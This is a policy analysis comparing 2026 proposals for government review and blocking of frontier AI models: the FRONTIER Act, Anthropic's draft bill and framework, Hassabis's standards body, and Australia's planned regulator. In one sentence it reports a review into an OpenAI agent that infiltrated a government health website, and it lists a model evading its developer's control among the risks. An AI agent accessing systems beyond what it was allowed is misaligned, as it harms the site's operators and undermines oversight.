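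One argument for publication is predictability. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to tell before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model, so that it can plan for the delay and prepare its safeguards. Critics also want officials to be accountable. The order provides for no unclassified reports to Congress, no role for the Government Accountability Office and, according to Hickok, no access through freedom of information requests. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a rival bill, wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned".

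Secrecy also favours large companies. Suppose a developer submits three models, which score 50, 60 and 70 on the classified benchmark, and learns that only the last is covered. It can then infer that the threshold is above 60 and no higher than 70. The order allows the government to share assessments with developers, so companies that take part often will gradually learn roughly where the threshold is, while newcomers, smaller competitors and the public will not.

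The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because officials can publish a threshold without publishing the test. De Mooy's precedent is export control, where for decades the government has published limits such as encryption key length or chip performance while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, the public rule might cover any model that can break into well-defended systems without human help. An attacker would learn very little from that wording, and the NSA could keep its test systems and the flaws in them secret.

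It would leave some uncertainty, because officials would still have to decide what "well-defended" means. De Mooy therefore wants a fixed set of outcomes, each with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. If the deadline passed without a decision, the developer could release the model. In effect, this would give the government a veto with a deadline, though Congress would have to grant any new power to block a model.

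The strongest arguments for secrecy apply to the contents of the test, not to how long a review may last, how many models officials have reviewed, or whether a review has ended in a restriction. De Mooy proposes publishing yearly figures on all of these, along with prompt notice of any restriction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise objects to accepting the results of powerful AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Officials could meet much of that objection by publishing this information while keeping the test questions classified.

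## Proposals to let a regulator or a court block a model

The Commerce Department had no published rules for stopping a model when it restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that US officials privately admit they cannot leave frontier AI entirely unregulated. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept outside testing and some power to limit access to dangerous systems, but they disagree about who should hold that power.

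Four proposals from 2026 give different answers:

- On 10 June, two days before the suspension, Dario Amodei called for a government agency that can block unsafe models. Anthropic (2026) sets out the details in its Advanced AI Framework.
- In July, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body funded mostly by the industry.
- Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with four colleagues on 23 July.
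- Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico revealed on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The table compares them. Its last column relies on press accounts of the draft.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk despite safeguards | Benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class" | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of mass harm from one of three listed causes |
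| Who assesses it | The developer and an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Licensed evaluators and the Commerce secretary | Evaluators registered with Commerce |
| Who can stop the model | An agency, or a court at its request | Nobody at first; later the body, by failing the model | The Commerce secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
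| Time limits | None fixed | Review of up to 30 days before release | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | 72 hours for the evaluator; none reported for Commerce or the judge |
| If nobody acts | The model stays available | The release goes ahead at first; once a pass is compulsory, it waits | The model stays available, and any existing order lapses | The model stays available |

### Amodei's agency

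Amodei wants the government to block dangerous models the way it stops unsafe aircraft from taking off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). The plan is less strict than the comparison suggests, because an aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can sell a new design, whereas under Anthropic's framework a developer could release a model unless the agency or a court blocked it.

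The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an evaluator with no financial interest in the company would publish a review of it. The agency could act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluation;
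- the evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

Only the last requires anyone to estimate the risk. A company that denied its evaluator access to a model could therefore lose the right to release new models, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The other remedies are fines and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

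Anthropic offers these powers as options for lawmakers to combine, and suggests lawmakers could start with a lighter version. One option would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. That would stop officials from inventing a danger, but it would also stop them from acting on intelligence about an attacker if the evaluator had found nothing wrong.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis bases his proposed standards body on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates US brokers under government oversight. The body would set benchmarks and update its tests, perhaps quarterly. At first, developers whose models scored highly enough would voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

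This last step would create a permission requirement. Hassabis does not specify who would decide whether the tests were good enough, what would happen if a review took longer than 30 days, or where a developer could appeal. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary", but he does not state a threshold for that either.

The benchmarks would select the most capable models, which may not be the most dangerous. A small model that was poor at most tasks but very good at designing pathogens might escape review, since non-frontier models would be exempt.

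### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the company and Commerce at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

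An evaluator who found that a model's safeguards were inadequate and that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The secretary could also act without a referral. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

- The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, Commerce must decide by 10 April.
- The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless Commerce has replaced it with a final one.
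- A final order issued on 14 April lapses on 13 July, unless the secretary renews it on the basis of a new finding.

The suspension therefore ends unless the secretary keeps justifying it, whereas a bank regulator must keep justifying why a failing bank remains open.

The secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would hear the developer's case. Until there was a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's two models were offline for 19 days in June, well under the 45-day limit, so Commerce could repeat a suspension of that length without having to defend its evidence in court. But Commerce would have to state its reasons in the order and send Congress a copy within three days.

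### The Anthropic draft, step by step

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could not suspend a model itself. The procedure has four steps, according to CNA:

1. An evaluator registered with Commerce periodically assesses the developer and its models. The developer can pay the evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
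3. Commerce may ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC, to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

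Despite its 72-hour limit, the draft as reported could let an evaluator that discovers the danger on day 10 of a 60-day assessment wait until day 63 to tell Commerce. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the evaluator determines that the risk exists, so if it did so on day 10, it would have to tell Commerce by day 13.

The October draft is also narrower than Anthropic's June framework, which includes a fourth category of risk, automated AI research, and would let an agency act on a "significant" risk or a missing evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

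Safety advocates objected angrily that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). His description does not mention imminence, so a revision that followed it closely could cover many more models.

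### A serious risk that is not imminent

A hypothetical model could help a trained biologist make a pathogen they could not make without it. An evaluator estimates a 1 in 200 chance each year of an attack that kills about 20,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Preparing an attack would take at least a year, and there is no sign that anyone has started.

| Condition in the draft | The invented model | Met? |
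|---|---|---|
| A listed cause | Biological weapon | Yes |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | About 20,000 deaths | Yes |
| Foreseeable | The evaluator has described how it could happen | Yes |
| Imminent | At least a year away, with no known attacker | No |

If "imminent" has its ordinary meaning, the evaluator would not have to report this model within 72 hours. Commerce would have no grounds to ask for a suspension, and no other federal agency could order one. The developer could keep selling the model for five years, and the chance of an attack in that time would be about 2.5% (1 − 0.995⁵). The risk would become imminent only once an attacker was nearly ready, and officials might not know about the attacker.

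Anthropic's June framework would cover this model, because the evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act might cover it too, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and the risk is present today even though the attack is not. A developer would reply that this reading makes every catastrophic risk from an existing model imminent, so the word "imminent" adds nothing. A court would probably have to settle the question.

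Even without an emergency order, the FRONTIER Act would require the evaluator to report the weakness and recommend corrections, and would give the developer 14 days to respond. The bill does not require the developer to make the corrections, though Commerce's regulations could.

Critics also consider the harm thresholds too high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by AI companies has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This objection is weak, because a model can pose such a risk before it has harmed anyone. A stronger objection is that the FRONTIER Act counts only the harm from a single incident. A model could enable 1,000 cyberattacks costing $5 million each, or $5 billion in total, without any attack coming near the threshold.

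A high threshold is easier to justify for suspending a model than for milder measures, because hospitals and banks may depend on the model. But if the threshold for suspension is high, a lower one has to require the developer to fix the problem, and neither bill clearly does this.

### Australia's plan and the state of the bills in December

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced a new regulator for frontier AI. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. The announcement came with the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website.

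Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what the government has yet to define, including which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as a serious risk and how quickly companies must report incidents. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not given amounts or a start date. None of the six duties requires a company to wait for approval, and the government has not announced a power to block models. The regulator's role could therefore range from receiving reports to issuing licences.

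In the US, no proposal appears to have become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and there is no sign that it has moved since. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft on 5 November, according to Baker Botts, and no revised version appears to be public. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks. Hassabis wanted his standards body to begin work before the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have started.

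### Delay, competition and expertise

The Trump administration objects mainly that regulation would slow American companies. Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". According to TechCentral, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

The objection applies mostly to Hassabis's compulsory pass, because the other three proposals would not make a harmless model wait for approval. Even with a fixed 30-day review, a company that finishes a model every two months could still release six a year, each a month later, because it could train the next one during the review.

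Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model wherever its developer is based, but he does not explain how a US body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. TechCentral notes that some of these developers publish their models for download. A US rule could keep American companies from selling a dangerous model while a similar Chinese one remained available to everyone. That weakens the case for blocking a model whose abilities are already widespread, but not the case for blocking one well ahead of its competitors.

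Critics also doubt that a regulator would know enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal under which the evaluator could not block a release. The paper concludes that most of what the system needs has not been built yet. Anthropic concedes in its framework that a mature field of independent evaluators does not exist.

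The proposals try to build the technical capacity a regulator would need. Hassabis wants industry to pay for experts and computation. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers up to a year to hire an evaluator after Commerce licensed the first suitable one, but the secretary could issue emergency orders without an evaluator. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has published methods for making one. The secretary could therefore avoid the requirement by publishing no methods, which is a bad incentive for a regulator short of expertise.

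Amodei worries that government action is already at least a year behind the technology. Waiting until evaluators are ready would widen that gap, so starting with evaluations and narrow emergency powers makes more sense than requiring every model to pass tests that nobody has validated.

### Capture by the companies and misuse by the government

Two of the four proposals come from Anthropic or its chief executive and a third from the head of Google DeepMind, and all three would regulate the proposers' own companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, fears that if only the companies take part, they will solve their own problems and governments will merely appear to be acting.

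The companies can reply that they know the technology best and that the House bill shows lawmakers can write their own rules. Who pays the evaluators may matter more than who drafts the law. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* argues that letting laboratories pay them creates a conflict of interest. A ban on payment by results does not fully solve this, because a laboratory can still decline to rehire an evaluator it finds too critical.

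Anthropic's June framework suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random, which would remove much of this pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would instead have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give evaluators a good reason to document problems. However, an evaluator could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

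Both bills would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This matters for regulatory capture because states could no longer make up for weak federal rules in those areas. Cimino has promised to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down its models.

The opposite fear is that officials will use a blocking power against companies they dislike. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned after the June suspension that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" against "any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient". Anthropic has particular reason to worry because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February.

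But the existing powers would remain even if no law were passed. LawAI, Bullock's organisation, argues that the June suspension made legislation on these risks urgent, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also criticises the lack of an established procedure. A standards body alone would not help, since officials could still bypass it with export controls.

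The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. Because the rule depends on the reason for the restriction, officials who cited a lesser danger could argue that it did not apply, and so avoid the hearing and time limits that come with emergency orders. The bill partly closes this gap by covering actions that rest "in substantial part" on a catastrophic risk.

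Anthropic's October draft gives companies stronger protection because a judge must agree before a model is blocked. If the court took two weeks, a dangerous model could stay online for that long. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would normally have to hear the company and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, but could skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger was too imminent to wait. Anthropic's June framework, unlike its October draft as reported, would let the agency restrict a model immediately in an emergency, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. If that period were two weeks, officials could respond to a real emergency, and a company they had wrongly targeted could offer its model again much sooner than under a 45-day order.
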